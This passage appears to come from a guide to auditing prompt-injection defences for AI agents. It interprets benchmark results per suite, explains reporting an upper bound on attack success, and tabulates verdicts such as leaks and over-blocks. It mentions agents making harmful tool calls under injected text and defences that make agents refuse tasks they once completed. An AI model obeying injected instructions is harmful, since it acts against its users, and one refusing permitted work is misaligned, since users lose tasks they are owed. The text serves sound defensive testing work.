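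If a defence must stop at least 80% of attacks and lose no more than 10 points of utility, the invented defence leaks in Slack, and both leaks and over-blocks in Travel. It holds in Workspace, where it stops 89% of attacks and loses one task in 40, but the auditor should still look at the six attacks that got through. If all six share one attacker goal, the defence has a specific gap that doesn't show in the average. The defence also holds in Banking, but its developer wrote it for that suite, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

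A verdict of "holds" applies only to the attacks tested, and the auditor should report it with the upper bound on the attack success rate. Even if no attack succeeded, that bound would be 19.3% for Workspace if each of its 14 goals counts as one independent trial.

| Verdict | Attacks | User's tasks | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Few survive, and many succeeded without the defence | The agent completes nearly as many as before | Add new attacker goals to lower the upper bound |
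| Leaks | Many survive | Utility may be high or low | Check whether the harmful calls used unlisted tools, unchecked arguments or unlabelled sources |
| Over-blocks | Few or many survive | The agent fails many that it completed before | Read the refusals, port the defence and test both security and utility again |
| Cannot tell | The text didn't arrive, the checker was wrong, few attacks worked without the defence, or the interval is too wide | Utility may still reveal over-blocking | Repair or enlarge the test before judging security |
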